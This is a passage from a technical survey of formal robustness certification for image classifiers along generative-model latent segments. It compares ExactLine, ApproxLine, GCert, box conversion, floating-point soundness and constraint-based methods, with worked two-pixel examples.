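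The chain then enters the earlier classifier, whose outputs are s = x1 + x2 and y = |x1 − x2|. On the first piece, x1 − x2 runs from −0.6 to −0.4, so it stays negative. On the second piece, it runs from −0.4 to 0.6 and changes sign 40% of the way along, which adds one breakpoint at t = 0.7.

| t | Image | x1 − x2 | s | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.2, 0.8) | −0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | (0.5, 0.9) | −0.4 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
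| 0.7 | (0.62, 0.62) | 0 | 1.24 | 0 |
| 1 | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |

At all four breakpoints, s is at least 0.9 and y is at most 0.7, so properties A and B hold for every image the model produces.

Property C, which requires s + y to be at least 1.1, shows why the bend matters. The sum s + y is twice the brightness of the brighter pixel, and its lowest value in the table is 1.24, so C holds on the chain. But a certifier that passes one convex set of images from the model to the classifier cannot prove C, because that set contains the average of the two endpoint images, (0.5, 0.5), where s + y is 1.

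Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020), in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, make this argument with photographs of faces. A convex set that contains a face turned left and the same face turned right also contains their pixel-wise average, a meaningless overlay of the two. A classifier may well mislabel this overlay, although the generative model never produces it.

### Merging pieces into boxes

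According to Mirman and colleagues, the number of pieces is a more serious problem for generative models than for classifiers, because better generative models produce more pieces. Their tool, ApproxLine, keeps the exact chain while it is short and replaces some pieces with boxes when it grows too long. Mirman, Hägele and colleagues published a later version, GenProve, in *Robustness Certification with Generative Models* (2021).

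ApproxLine works with a list of segments and boxes. It passes each segment through the next layer as ExactLine does, and each box by interval bound propagation. Before a convolutional layer, it looks for chains with more than 1,000 breakpoints and replaces runs of short neighbouring segments in them with a single box per run. Long segments remain exact, which makes sense because the box around a long diagonal segment contains many points far from it. If no segments are replaced, the result is the same as ExactLine's. If the whole input segment is put in a box at the start, the method is just interval bound propagation.

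The tool also records the fraction of the latent segment that each item on the list accounts for. When a breakpoint splits a segment, the two parts share its fraction in proportion to their lengths, and when several segments go into one box, the box gets the sum of their fractions. The tool can then bound the fraction of the latent segment on which the label is correct. A box counts towards the lower bound only if all of it has the correct label, and towards the upper bound if any of it does. For segments that are not in a box, the tool computes the fraction with the correct label exactly.

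In the paper's worked example, a chain in two dimensions has breakpoints (1, 2), (−1, 3), (−1, 3.5), (1, 4.5) and (3.5, 2). Its four segments account for 20%, 20%, 20% and 40% of the latent segment. A ReLU layer splits the first and third segments in half, where the first coordinate changes sign, giving six segments. ApproxLine replaces the first five with one box, in which the first coordinate lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 2 and 4.5. This box accounts for 60% of the latent segment.

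After the last affine layer, the whole box has the correct label, but part of the last segment does not. The label is therefore correct on at least 60% of the latent segment, plus whatever part of the last 40% passes the exact check. Here the box does not loosen the bound, because all five segments inside it have the correct label.

For the main experiment, Mirman and colleagues used CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs labelled with 40 attributes such as "bald" or "young". An encoder turned each photograph into a latent point, and a decoder with 74,128 neurons turned latent points back into images. A separate network with 24,676 neurons detected the attributes. Mirman and colleagues took 100 pairs of photographs, each pair showing the same person with the same attributes, and bounded the fraction of the segment between the two latent points on which the detector's output stays correct,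 averaged over all pairs and attributes.

ApproxLine's lower and upper bounds differed by less than 0.002 on average and took less than 30 seconds to compute. The exact method often ran out of the graphics card's 12 GB of memory, and a fast variant of zonotopes proved nothing. Random sampling, at 99.99% confidence, often exceeded the 60-second limit before its interval was as narrow as ApproxLine's.

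More precise zonotope methods, including DeepZ, needed too much memory for these networks, so Mirman and colleagues compared them on handwritten digits. Neither zonotope method could prove anything for any of the 100 pairs. The exact method gave perfect answers but took more than twice as long as ApproxLine. The paper's main text gives the digit decoder 74,128 neurons, the same as the face decoder, but an appendix gives 14,512. The smaller number matches the layers listed there, so this comparison probably used a much smaller network.

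Mirman and colleagues followed the latent segment between a photograph of a turned head and its mirror image. Using ApproxLine, they proved that at least 32 of the 40 attributes stay the same for every image along the segment. In another test, they moved the latent point of a face in the direction that adds a moustache, and proved that 30 attributes, including "bald" and "young", don't change. The attribute "no beard" kept its value on between 83.522% and 83.528% of the segment.

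That percentage measures distance in latent space. If half of the moustache appears in the first tenth of the segment, the percentage is a poor measure of how much moustache the detector tolerates. The images along the segment also start from the decoder's reconstruction of the photograph, which can differ from the original.

### How GCert chooses its segment

Mirman and colleagues mostly take both ends of the latent segment from real photographs, whereas GCert needs only one image. It starts from a latent point z that the generative model G maps to that image, chooses a direction v, and uses the segment from z to z + δv, where δ sets the size of the change.

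The direction comes from the Jacobian of G at z, the matrix of derivatives that measure how fast each pixel changes with each latent coordinate. A singular value decomposition of this matrix gives mutually perpendicular directions, ordered by how strongly the image changes along them. Yuan and colleagues use different directions for different changes, such as rotating an object or closing a person's eyes. For a change that should affect only one region, they also remove the part of the direction that alters the background.

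A model must learn to produce rotated images, so the published code, *Research Artifact of USENIX Security 2023 Paper*, rotates the training images by random angles. One of its examples uses only whole-degree angles from −180 to 179, so the model has to interpolate the fractional angles.

Training also includes a continuity penalty, which should make the image change evenly as the latent point moves. The training program picks two random latent points, z1 and z2, and a random number γ between 0 and 1. It then compares the image at the point a fraction γ of the way from z1 to z2 with a mixture of the images at z1 and z2.

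Finally, the last layer of G must be piecewise linear. Many image models end with tanh or sigmoid to keep pixel values within a fixed range, and ExactLine can't follow either function. A piecewise-linear function such as ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) can limit the range instead. It leaves values between 0 and 1 unchanged, sets lower values to 0, and sets higher values to 1.

GCert then passes the latent segment to an existing certifier. For exact results, the code runs GenProve without merging, which makes it equivalent to ExactLine.

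### Does the chain contain every rotation?

Yuan and colleagues claim that this way of describing the input set allows sound and complete certification. This is correct, up to rounding, for the images that the generative model produces along the segment. For the claim to hold for real rotations, the chain would also have to contain every real rotation of the image in the chosen range, and only real rotations. Otherwise, a proof could miss a rotation that the classifier gets wrong, or a counterexample might be an image that no rotation produces.

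The paper's soundness proof is by contradiction. It assumes that the segment misses some changed image and concludes that two different latent points must then produce the same output. This conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose the real change is the straight two-pixel segment from (0.2, 0.8) to (0.8, 0.2), and the generative model is the small one above with the bend at t = 0.5. The model is continuous and produces both endpoints correctly, but it misses every real image between them, including (0.5, 0.5). No two values of t produce the same image, because x1 increases steadily with t.

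The argument would be sound for images with a single pixel, because a continuous function that starts at 0.2 and ends at 0.8 must take every value in between. With two or more pixels, continuity and the correct endpoints are not enough, since a continuous path can go around any given image. The proof must also assume that the model reproduces the real change at every point, but that assumption already contains the conclusion.

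The training penalty doesn't guarantee that this assumption holds. Every ReLU network is continuous with or without a penalty, so the penalty can only make the path between images straighter. If the penalty were zero for all pairs of latent points, the image halfway between a digit and its rotated version would be their pixel-wise average rather than a digit turned halfway. A model that rotates the digit must therefore have a positive penalty, and training has to balance even changes against realistic images.

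The formula also seems to contain an error. The published code computes the mean square of

γG(z2) − G(z) − (1 − γ)G(z1),

where z is the latent point between z1 and z2, and the formula in the paper has the same signs. To compare G(z) with the mixture of the other two images, the last term should have a plus sign. As written, a model that interpolates perfectly gets the value −2(1 − γ)G(z1), so it still pays a penalty unless all its pixel values are zero. If Yuan and colleagues trained their models with this formula, the penalty pulled pixel values towards zero. The chains would still be exact for the resulting models, but the penalty would be even weaker evidence that the models rotate images correctly.

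The other half of the claim, that the chain contains only real rotations, has a similar gap because the Jacobian only describes how the image changes close to z. In the small model, the second pixel brightens at a rate of 0.2 up to t = 0.5 and then darkens at a rate of 1.4. The derivative at t = 0 gives only the first rate. Similarly, a latent direction that rotates a digit at first may begin to change its shape further along.

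Yuan and colleagues therefore check samples of the produced images. For geometric changes, their code fits the smallest enclosing rectangle to check whether the image changed as intended. Such checks can expose a bad model, but they cover only finitely many of the images, and the certifier was meant to cover all of them.

DeepG doesn't depend on a model in this way, because its bounds come from the rotation formula. So for rotations, a proof from GCert gives a weaker guarantee than one from DeepG, even though GCert's chain is exact and DeepG's set is an enclosure. Generative models are more useful for changes that have no formula, such as ageing or closing the eyes, where the true set has no independent definition. Mirman and colleagues suggest that even someone who trusts neither network can use the result to check whether the generative model and the classifier agree.

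*Efficient Verification of Neural Networks Against LVM Based Specifications* (Hanspal, 2023) also defines its input sets in latent space, using latent variable models, which consist of an encoder and a decoder. Training such a model with additional labels can separate the latent dimensions so that each one captures a particular feature of the images. A range of values for one dimension then describes a change in that feature, provided the training has separated it from the others.

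If several latent dimensions vary at once, the input set is no longer a segment, so the breakpoints cannot be sorted along a single line. Sotoudeh and Thakur leave extending ExactLine to such sets for future work.

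## Turning a segment into per-pixel bounds

ExactLine describes the images on a latent segment exactly, as a chain of straight pieces, but most certifiers take a box as their input set. To use such a certifier, we have to replace the chain with a lower and an upper bound for each pixel.

Each pixel's lower and upper bounds are the smallest and largest values it has at any breakpoint. These bounds define the smallest box that contains the whole chain.

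To prove this, let p and q be neighbouring breakpoints. On the piece between them, pixel i has the value p_i + α(q_i − p_i), with α between 0 and 1. This value is linear in α, so its extremes on the piece are p_i and q_i. Every image on the chain lies on some piece, so the value of pixel i always lies between its smallest and largest breakpoint values. The breakpoints are also on the chain, so tightening any bound would exclude at least one of them.

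Sotoudeh and Thakur use the same fact to find breakpoints. Mirman and colleagues bound each coordinate of a single segment by the smaller and larger of its values at the two endpoints. They merge the boxes of several segments into the smallest box that contains them all. Merging the boxes of every segment in a chain gives the same box as the rule above.

The small generative model from the previous section produces a chain with the breakpoints (0.2, 0.8), (0.5, 0.9) and (0.8, 0.2). The smallest and largest values of each pixel at these breakpoints define the box, which is [0.2, 0.8] for the first pixel and [0.2, 0.9] for the second.

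Using only the two ends of the chain would give [0.2, 0.8] for both pixels and miss the value 0.9, which would make the method unsound. From that smaller box, a certifier could prove that s + y is at most 1.6, because s + y is twice the brightness of the brighter pixel and neither pixel exceeds 0.8. But the model produces the image (0.5, 0.9), where s + y is 1.8.

Evenly spaced samples have the same problem. At t = 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, the second pixel never exceeds 0.867. Extra points on the chain are harmless. For example, the classifier adds a breakpoint at t = 0.7, where the image is (0.62, 0.62), and including it leaves the box unchanged.

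The rule also works for a generative model that ends with a sigmoid. ExactLine can't handle the sigmoid, but the function is increasing and acts on each pixel separately, so each pixel's minimum and maximum along a piece stay at the breakpoints. A program that uses only pixel bounds can therefore keep the sigmoid.

### The algorithm and its cost

The program goes through the breakpoints once:

1. Set both l and u to the first breakpoint.
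2. For each further breakpoint b and each pixel i, replace l_i with b_i if b_i is smaller, and replace u_i with b_i if b_i is larger.

With K breakpoints and n pixel values, this takes 2(K − 1)n comparisons. For a chain of 10,000 pieces and CIFAR-10 images with 3,072 values, that is about 61 million comparisons, far less work than computing the breakpoints.

The program can process the chain in parts instead of storing all of it. ExactLine's implementation divides a segment this way when the neuron values at all the breakpoints would take too much memory. Once the program has updated the 2n bounds with the breakpoints of one part, it can discard those breakpoints.

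A quicker method would skip the breakpoints and pass the interval [0, 1] for t through the generative model with interval bound propagation. In the example, the second pixel is 0.8 + 0.2t − 1.6 ReLU(t − 0.5). Interval arithmetic separately bounds the two terms that contain t and gives [0, 1], whereas the true range is [0.2, 0.9]. Both methods produce sound boxes, but only the one that uses the breakpoints produces the smallest box.

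### How much the box adds

Even the smallest box contains images that are not on the chain. For a linear function and a single straight segment, the effect of these extra images has an exact formula.

Let c be the weights of the function and d = q − p the difference between the segment's endpoints. Along the segment, the function changes by α Σ c_i d_i, so its range has width |Σ c_i d_i|. In the box, each pixel varies independently over a range of width |d_i|, so the function's range has width Σ |c_i d_i|.

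Let P be the sum of the positive products c_i d_i, and N the sum of the absolute values of the negative ones. The range has width |P − N| on the segment and P + N on the box, so the box adds twice the smaller of P and N. Both ranges have the same centre, so half of the extra width goes to each end. A certifier that has to prove a lower bound therefore gets a bound that is lower by exactly the smaller of P and N when it uses the box instead of the segment.

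There is no loss if all nonzero products have the same sign. This happens when every pixel with a positive weight brightens and every pixel with a negative weight darkens, or the reverse. The loss is worst when pixels trade brightness. On the straight two-pixel segment, d is (0.6, −0.6), and both cases occur:

| Function | Products | Range on the segment | Range on the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 − x2 | 0.6, 0.6 | [−0.6, 0.6] | [−0.6, 0.6] |
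| x1 + x2 | 0.6, −0.6 | 1 | [0.4, 1.6] |

The loss can be much larger with more pixels. If half of the 784 pixels of an MNIST image brighten by 0.1, the other half darken by 0.1, and all weights are 1, the weighted sum of the pixels stays constant on the segment, but its range on the box has width 78.4. If the products of weight and pixel change all have the same size and random signs, the range on the box is roughly √n times as wide as on the segment, or about 55 times for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values.

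The input of every neuron in the first hidden layer is a linear function of the pixels plus a constant, so the formula gives the loss for each of these neurons. Some neurons that are stable on the segment therefore become unstable on the box.

Enclosing a whole chain in one box can lose precision in a second way. Take the chain from (0.5, 0.2) to (0.9, 0.9) to (0.2, 0.5). Both pixels brighten on the first piece and darken on the second, so a box around either piece alone gives the exact range of x1 + x2 on that piece. The sum is never below 0.7 on the chain. But the first pixel reaches its minimum of 0.2 at the end of the chain, and the second reaches the same minimum at the start. A single box around the chain therefore includes the point (0.2, 0.2), where the sum is only 0.4. Using a separate box for each piece avoids this loss.

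Batten and colleagues similarly argue that, for rotated images, boxes and single pairs of linear bounds miss most of the complexity of the true set.

### A failure on the box

For the chain from the generative model, the box affects the earlier properties as follows:

| Property | Range on the chain | Range on the box | Result on the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: s ≥ 0.9 | s in [1, 1.4] | s in [0.4, 1.7] | false |
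| B: y ≤ 0.7 | y in [0, 0.6] | y in [0, 0.7] | true, with no margin |
| C: s + y ≥ 1.1 | s + y in [1.24, 1.8] | s + y in [0.4, 1.8] | false |

All three properties hold on the chain. A complete certifier that receives the box will prove B and correctly report that A and C are false on the box. The certifier is complete only for the set it receives, so a reported failure no longer shows that the classifier makes a mistake on an image from the generative model.

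To check whether a reported counterexample lies on the chain, a program can take one pixel that changes in each piece, work out α from its value, and compare the other pixels with their values at that α. The image (0.2, 0.2), for example, fails this test because the first pixel is 0.2 only at t = 0, where the second pixel is 0.8.

Rejecting one counterexample does not prove the property, because the certifier may return another of the infinitely many images in the same region of the box. After a failure, the user therefore needs a different input set or an exact method.

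*Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* states that complete certification requires an input set that contains all the changed images and no others. Yet its overview suggests passing GCert's "precise" input set to existing certifiers as per-pixel bounds. Certifiers can use those bounds, but the resulting set is no longer precise.

The paper's test of complete certification avoids the problem by running ExactLine on the latent segment. Yuan and colleagues measured how far the model could rotate each of 100 handwritten digits before the classifier's label changed. The average was 41.1° for a classifier with three fully connected layers and 72.3° for one with four convolutional and two fully connected layers. Training the larger classifier on transformed images raised its average to 90.0°. Each analysis took less than four seconds. Because the input set is exact,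 each limit is the angle at which the label changes on the model's images, whereas a limit computed on a box would only be the angle at which the proof stops working.

A single box also prevents useful bounds on the fraction of the segment that is classified correctly. If GenProve puts the whole latent segment in one box, it can prove only that the label is always correct or always wrong. Otherwise, its bounds are 0% and 100%.

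### GCert's pixel bounds compared with DeepG's

In one experiment comparing GCert with DeepG, Yuan and colleagues computed the chain for each of 100 random MNIST images and used it to find a lower and an upper bound for every pixel. They then averaged the gap between the two bounds.

| Change | Tool | Mean gap | Median gap | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation, ±30° | DeepG | 0.120 | 0.116 | 2.12 s |
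| Rotation, ±30° | GCert | 0.075 | 0.076 | 0.16 s |
| Translation, ±4 | DeepG | 0.144 | 0.146 | 2.57 s |
| Translation, ±4 | GCert | 0.087 | 0.083 | 0.21 s |

GCert's mean gap is 37.5% narrower than DeepG's for rotation and 39.6% narrower for translation, which agrees with the "around 40%" in the paper's evaluation. The "around 60% tighter" in the introduction matches how much wider DeepG's mean gap is than GCert's, which is 60% for rotation and 66% for translation.

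The times don't include training the generative model, which was done once for all images and took about 150 seconds. Yuan and colleagues don't credit their method for the difference in speed, because DeepG ran on CPUs and GCert on a GPU. They also stress that they computed the pixel bounds only for this comparison and that GCert's exact form is the chain.

The narrower gap is weak evidence that GCert encloses rotations better, because the two tools enclose different sets. Balunović and colleagues built DeepG to enclose the images the rotation formula produces, while GCert encloses the images a generative model produces along a latent segment. If the model leaves out some real rotations, GCert's bounds can be narrower because they don't have to cover those images.

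The two-pixel chains show how this can happen. Suppose the real change follows the bent chain through (0.5, 0.9), but a model has learned the straight segment between the same ends. The model's box looks tighter, with an average width of 0.6 compared with 0.65 for the real one, but it misses real images.

Yuan and colleagues tested how their models behave between the ends of a segment. They generated 100 pairs of images that differ by a known change, such as a rotation by 30°, and sampled points on the latent segment between them. In 10,000 checks for each type of change, the rectangle around the object never differed from the rectangles at the ends by more than the allowed amount. This is good evidence that the models don't overshoot the intended angle, but it provides little evidence about pixel bounds, because a digit can have the right angle and still have pixels that are too dark or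 too bright.

A more direct test would rotate each digit with the formula at many angles and count the pixel values that fall outside GCert's bounds. Even one such value would prove that the box does not contain all real rotations.

It is also unclear whether the gaps measure the same thing. The gap between DeepG's two lines at one angle can be much smaller than the pixel's range over all angles. For the made-up pixel in the section on rotations, the gap is 0.125 and the range is 0.5. The paper does not specify which of the two it reports for DeepG. The guide to the published code, *Research Artifact of USENIX Security 2023 Paper*, describes scripts for the rectangle measurements but none for the pixel bounds.

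### Rounding the bounds outward

The proof of the conversion rule assumes exact breakpoints, but rounding can make ExactLine place a breakpoint slightly too early or too late. The pixel values there also contain rounding errors.

A misplaced breakpoint can only make the box too small, because the point computed there still lies on the chain. Suppose the program puts the bend in the example at t = 0.501 instead of 0.5. The second pixel is 0.8986 there, so the program would use 0.8986 as its upper bound, although the pixel reaches 0.9 at the true bend.

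The remedy is to round outward, with each lower bound going down and each upper bound going up. Moving to the next number the computer can represent covers the error from the last rounding step, but not errors accumulated over many layers. For those, the program needs a bound on the total error.

One way to get such a bound is to replace each computed breakpoint with a small interval of t that is certain to contain the true one. Interval arithmetic, with outward rounding at every step, then gives a range for each pixel over that interval. For t between 0.499 and 0.501, the second pixel lies in [0.8982, 0.9002], which includes the true peak. The model is linear between these intervals, so no pixel can reach a new extreme there. The intervals must cover every true breakpoint, including any the program missed because a rounding error changed the sign of a neuron's input.

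Outward rounding can make a proof fail if there is no margin. With 0.9002 as the upper bound of the second pixel, y reaches 0.7002 on the box, so property B no longer holds there, even though y never exceeds 0.6 on the chain.

The program can widen the box further to cover saved images. Most image formats allow only 256 brightness levels, so saving an image can change each pixel by up to 1/510 of the brightness range. The saved image then usually lies slightly off the chain, so a proof for the exact chain doesn't cover it. Widening the box by 1/510 on every side ensures that a proof for the box covers the saved image too.

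### When the deployed network differs from the verified one

Even with correct pixel bounds, the network in the proof differs from the network in use, because the program that runs it rounds after every operation. The computed result can therefore depend on the order of the operations.

For example, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 should be 1. In standard 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, a computer that works from left to right gets 0, because it rounds 2^53 + 1 to 2^53. If it subtracts before adding the 1, it gets 1. Graphics cards add many numbers in parallel, and the order can change from one run to the next.

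In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) therefore distinguish theoretical from practical soundness. A certifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the exact output, and practically sound if they contain every output the deployed program can produce. They prove that interval arithmetic can be theoretically sound without being practically sound, even with outward rounding and a simple sum of constants. The same holds for zonotopes and for the linear bounds used in DeepPoly and CROWN, because these methods do much the same interval calculation for such a sum.

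To show that the difference matters, Szász and colleagues hid detectors in a classifier for handwritten digits. One detector adds 512 copies of 2/512, then adds 2^53, and then subtracts 2^53. In that order, the result is 2. If the computer starts with 2^53, each small number is rounded away and the result is 0, which switches on a hidden part of the network that changes the predicted digit.

Such a network can work well on one computer and fail on another. A network with a similar detector classified 98.11% of the test images correctly when a graphics card processed ten images at a time, but only 0.11% when the same card processed them one at a time.

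Szász and colleagues then ran eight verification tools on these networks, in ten configurations of hardware and numerical precision. For the first 100 MNIST test images, they checked whether each tool detected that the label could change.

| What triggers the hidden behaviour | Configurations that detected it |
|---|---|
| A different numerical precision | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, easiest detector | 10 of 10 |
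| Order of addition, detector described above | 4 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest detector | 0 of 10 |

The hardest detector did not trigger in any of the eight deployment settings that Szász and colleagues tried, so the failure is possible for that network but has not been observed. The other detectors changed the labels in at least one setting.

These networks were deliberately designed to behave this way, so the results don't show that ordinary networks often do. In an ordinary network, rounding usually changes the scores only slightly, so it matters mainly when a proof has almost no margin, as with property B on the box. Someone who gets a network from an untrusted source has more reason to worry, because a valid proof about the exact network doesn't rule out a hidden detector of this kind.

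Adding a fixed margin to the pixel bounds doesn't solve this problem. The detectors work even when the input is a single constant, so the error arises inside the network and can be as large as the attacker wants. Making the certifier follow the deployed program does help. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds contain the deployed output if the program always adds numbers in one fixed order and the certifier uses the same order, precision and rounding rules. They don't offer a practically sound tool, but mention fixed-point arithmetic as a possible alternative because its rounding errors have a known limit.

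## Keeping the relations between pixels

Users can avoid most or all of the loss that a single box causes by cutting the segment into short parts, making the position on the segment the network's input, starting from a zonotope or star set, or keeping the box and adding equations between pixels.

### Splitting the segment into boxes

The segment can be cut into k equal parts, with a box around each. On one part, each pixel changes by 1/k of its total change, so the box adds only 1/k as much to the range of a linear function as a single box around the whole segment. For the straight two-pixel segment, the single box gives s a lower bound of 0.4 instead of 1. With k boxes the bound is 1 − 0.6/k, so six boxes give 0.9, which is just enough for property A. Interval bound propagation also proves property B on these six boxes, because x1 − x2 doesn't change sign within any of them. Seven boxes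 would raise the lower bound of s to 0.914, leaving some room for rounding.

Unlike the pieces of a split box, these six boxes lie along the diagonal and leave out most of the square, including (0.2, 0.2).

If all n pixels change, cutting the segment into k equal parts reduces the total volume of the boxes by a factor of k^(n−1). Cutting a segment between two CIFAR-10 images in half can therefore reduce the volume by a factor of 2^3071, but the excess range of a linear function only halves. For a linear function, if a single box lowers the bound by M and the property holds on the segment with margin m, then M/m equal parts, rounded up, are enough for a proof. In the earlier example, where half of 784 pixels brighten by 0.1 and the others darken by 0.1, the box lowers the bound on their sum by 39.2, so a margin of 0.1 requires 392 boxes.

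For the bent chain from the small generative model, it makes sense to cut at the bend first. Both pixels brighten on the first piece, so one box gives the exact range of s there. On the second piece, one pixel brightens by 0.3 while the other darkens by 0.7, so a single box makes the lower bound on s 0.3 too low. Using three boxes for this piece reduces the error to 0.1, which is enough to prove A. Properties B and C also hold on all four boxes, so a complete certifier can prove all three properties. With a single box around the whole chain, A and C are false.

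This method works with every certifier that accepts boxes and takes k independent runs. Only the parts that fail need further cuts. The user can also join the boxes with "or" in one query. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists robustness over several boxes among the properties that the competition's format can express.

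### Making the position the input

Every image on the segment from a to b has the form

x = a + t(b − a), with t between 0 and 1.

This is an affine layer with one input, so the user can put it in front of the network. The input set is then the interval [0, 1], a one-dimensional box that describes the segment exactly.

Whether this helps depends on how the certifier handles the new layer. Interval bound propagation computes a box after every affine layer, so after this one it has the same box around the segment as before. The remedy is to merge the new layer with the network's first affine layer, Wx + c, which gives

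(Wa + c) + t W(b − a).

For the two-pixel segment, the merged layer computes

- x1 + x2 = 1
- x1 − x2 = −0.6 + 1.2t
- x2 − x1 = 0.6 − 1.2t

The first line no longer contains t, so interval arithmetic gives s = 1 and proves A. It still adds the separate ranges of h2 and h3, which gives an upper bound of 1.2 for y. Splitting the range of t at 0.5 solves this, because either h2 or h3 is then zero on each half. Splitting takes much less computation than before, since there is only one input to split.

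Zonotopes and linear bounds don't need the merged layer. A zonotope has t as its only generator, and with linear bounds, back-substitution continues from the pixels to t, so the t terms cancel in both. Each method proves A and B without cuts.

For a bent chain, the user can add one such layer per piece and run the certifier once for each. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* instead proposes putting the whole generative model in front of the classifier. The certifier then needs only one input interval, but it must also approximate the generative model's unstable neurons.

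In the small model, the only such neuron is r = ReLU(t − 0.5), and its upper bound is 0.5t. Since s = 1 + 0.8t − 1.6r, linear bounds give s ≥ 1, which proves A in one step. They also prove B. C requires s + y ≥ 1.1, but the linear bounds give only s + y ≥ 1 because the enclosure contains the average image (0.5, 0.5). Once the certifier splits at t = 0.5, the generative model is linear on each half. With suitable slopes for the classifier's neurons, the lower bounds on s + y are then 1.6 and 1.24, both exact.

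According to the paper, another advantage of joining the networks is that any improvement in how incomplete certifiers handle layers also tightens their description of the images.

The competition already includes networks of this kind. In the cGAN benchmark, a generative model turns a distance and four numbers describing the environment into a camera image of a vehicle ahead. A second network then estimates the distance from the image. The certifier must prove that the estimate stays close to the requested distance. Although the images have 32 × 32 or 64 × 64 pixels, the input set is only a five-dimensional box.

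A drawback is that the user has to write a new network file, and for a single segment the two images become part of its weights. Roy and colleagues object to merging networks before verification because the file in the proof is then no longer the file in use. VNN-LIB 2.0 lets a query name both networks and connect them with equations. For property A and a two-pixel generative model g, the query after the version line is:

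```
(declare-network g
  (declare-input T real [1])
  (declare-output I real [2]))
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [2]))
(assert (>= T[0] 0.0))
(assert (<= T[0] 1.0))
(assert (== X[0] I[0]))
(assert (== X[1] I[1]))
(assert (< Y[0] 0.9))
```

Both network files stay unchanged, but the certifier has to support queries with more than one network.

### Colour changes and rotations as extra layers

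*Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019) applies the same construction to changes in colour, brightness and angle. Its tool, Semantify-NN, adds layers that take the size of the change as input and compute the changed image.

Many of these changes need only ReLUs. For a pixel with value x, changing the contrast by c and the brightness by b and then clipping to valid values gives

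ReLU((1 + c)x + b) − ReLU((1 + c)x + b − 1).

The image is fixed, so x is a constant and the expressions inside the ReLUs are linear in c and b. Hue is a position on a colour wheel. As the hue changes, each of the red, green and blue values rises, falls or stays level along straight lines, so a few ReLUs can reproduce each value exactly. If only one of hue, saturation or lightness changes, the images therefore form a chain of line segments.

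The baseline used the same certification methods but gave them a lower and an upper bound for each pixel. The next table shows the largest change that each approach could certify on fully connected networks, averaged over 200 test images and randomly chosen wrong classes. Saturation and lightness run from 0 to 1. The last column shows the smallest change at which a grid search found a counterexample.

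| Dataset and change | Per-pixel bounds | Extra layers | Extra layers, range split | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, hue | 1.7° | 20.8° | 58.4° | 87.4° |
| GTSRB, hue | 5.5° | 46.3° | 138.6° | 143.3° |
| CIFAR-10, saturation | 0.004 | 0.101 | 0.314 | 0.342 |
| CIFAR-10, lightness | 0.001 | 0.047 | 0.244 | 0.263 |

Keeping the relations between pixels increased the certified change by factors of about 8 to 47, as the first two columns of results show. The third column is less useful for this comparison because it includes splitting the range, which was not done for the per-pixel baseline and would have improved its results too. The paper also reports a 51-fold improvement for the CIFAR-10 hue network after splitting. That figure is consistent with the attack's limit, but the certified values in the paper give a factor of about 35.

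Rotations are harder because a pixel's value changes very unevenly with the angle. With the extra layers alone, the average certified rotation was 0.63° for a small MNIST network and 0.006° for a CIFAR-10 network. Mohapatra and colleagues estimate that ordinary splitting would need about 40,000 parts.

Implicit splitting reduces this number. The certifier divides a range of angles into many small parts and computes each neuron's range on every part. It then merges these ranges and builds one set of linear bounds for all parts, so the slow matrix products happen only once. With 100 implicit parts in each half-degree interval, the average certified rotation rose to 46.2° on the MNIST network, where the attack's limit was 51.4°. On the CIFAR-10 network it rose to 14.8°, still far from the attack's limit of 37.5°.

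Implicit splitting cannot entirely replace ordinary splitting. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that if one set of linear bounds certifies some images, it also certifies every image in their convex hull. The average of two rotated 3s can look like an 8, and if the network labels it as an 8, no sound method can certify both 3s with a single set of linear bounds. A straight segment avoids this problem because it is already convex.

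Cohen and colleagues criticise Semantify-NN for approximating each operation of the rotation separately, which often gives loose bounds. They also say it relies on interval bound propagation, but Mohapatra and colleagues report using CROWN and CNN-Cert, which both use linear bounds. Cohen and colleagues built their own tool, Super-DeepG, into the auto_LiRPA library as a custom operation.

### Starting from a zonotope or star set

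A certifier that computes with zonotopes can start from one zonotope with a single generator for each piece of the chain. This avoids the extra layer, and it can need fewer sets than boxes do. For the bent chain, two zonotopes prove all three properties. On the second piece, s + y becomes

1.46 − 0.1 ε1 + 0.12 ε2 + 0.12 ε3,

which is at least 1.12, so C holds there. On the first piece no neuron is unstable, and the minimum is 1.6.

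A certifier that uses star sets can also start with one star set per piece. If it splits at every unstable neuron, it does essentially the same computation as ExactLine, although a general tool may still call a linear-programming solver to find ranges that could be computed directly from two endpoints.

The tools' descriptions in the 2025 competition report show which sets they compute with:

| Tool | Place in 2025 | Main method | Natural form for a segment |
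|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | linear bounds with branching | position as input |
| NeuralSAT | 2 | bounds combined with logical search | position as input |
| PyRAT | 3 | zonotopes | one generator |
| CORA | 4 | zonotopes | one generator |
| NNV | 5 | star sets | one basis vector |
| nnenum | 6 | star sets, with zonotopes for speed | one basis vector |

The last column is based on the tools' methods. A tool may still fail to recognise a segment in a query file, because its file reader may extract only the pixel bounds. CORA and NNV are MATLAB tools, so a user can construct the input set in code instead of using a query file. NNV can also compute the complete set of counterexample inputs, which for a segment would be the exact parts where the property fails.

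The version with t as input is an ordinary network with a box as its input set, so the two highest-ranked tools both accept it, even though neither is built around zonotopes or star sets. This makes the extra layer the most widely usable exact method.

### Adding linear constraints to a box

The last approach keeps the box and gives the certifier the relations between pixels as constraints. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez et al., 2025) presents two methods for using such constraints, both now part of α,β-CROWN.

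In the experiments, some of the constraints come from branching. When the certifier splits on a neuron and assumes that its input is positive, the neuron's linear upper bound must be positive too, which gives an inequality on the pixels. Linear bounds on the output give further inequalities. If such a bound already proves the property on one side of a plane, the certifier only needs to check the other side.

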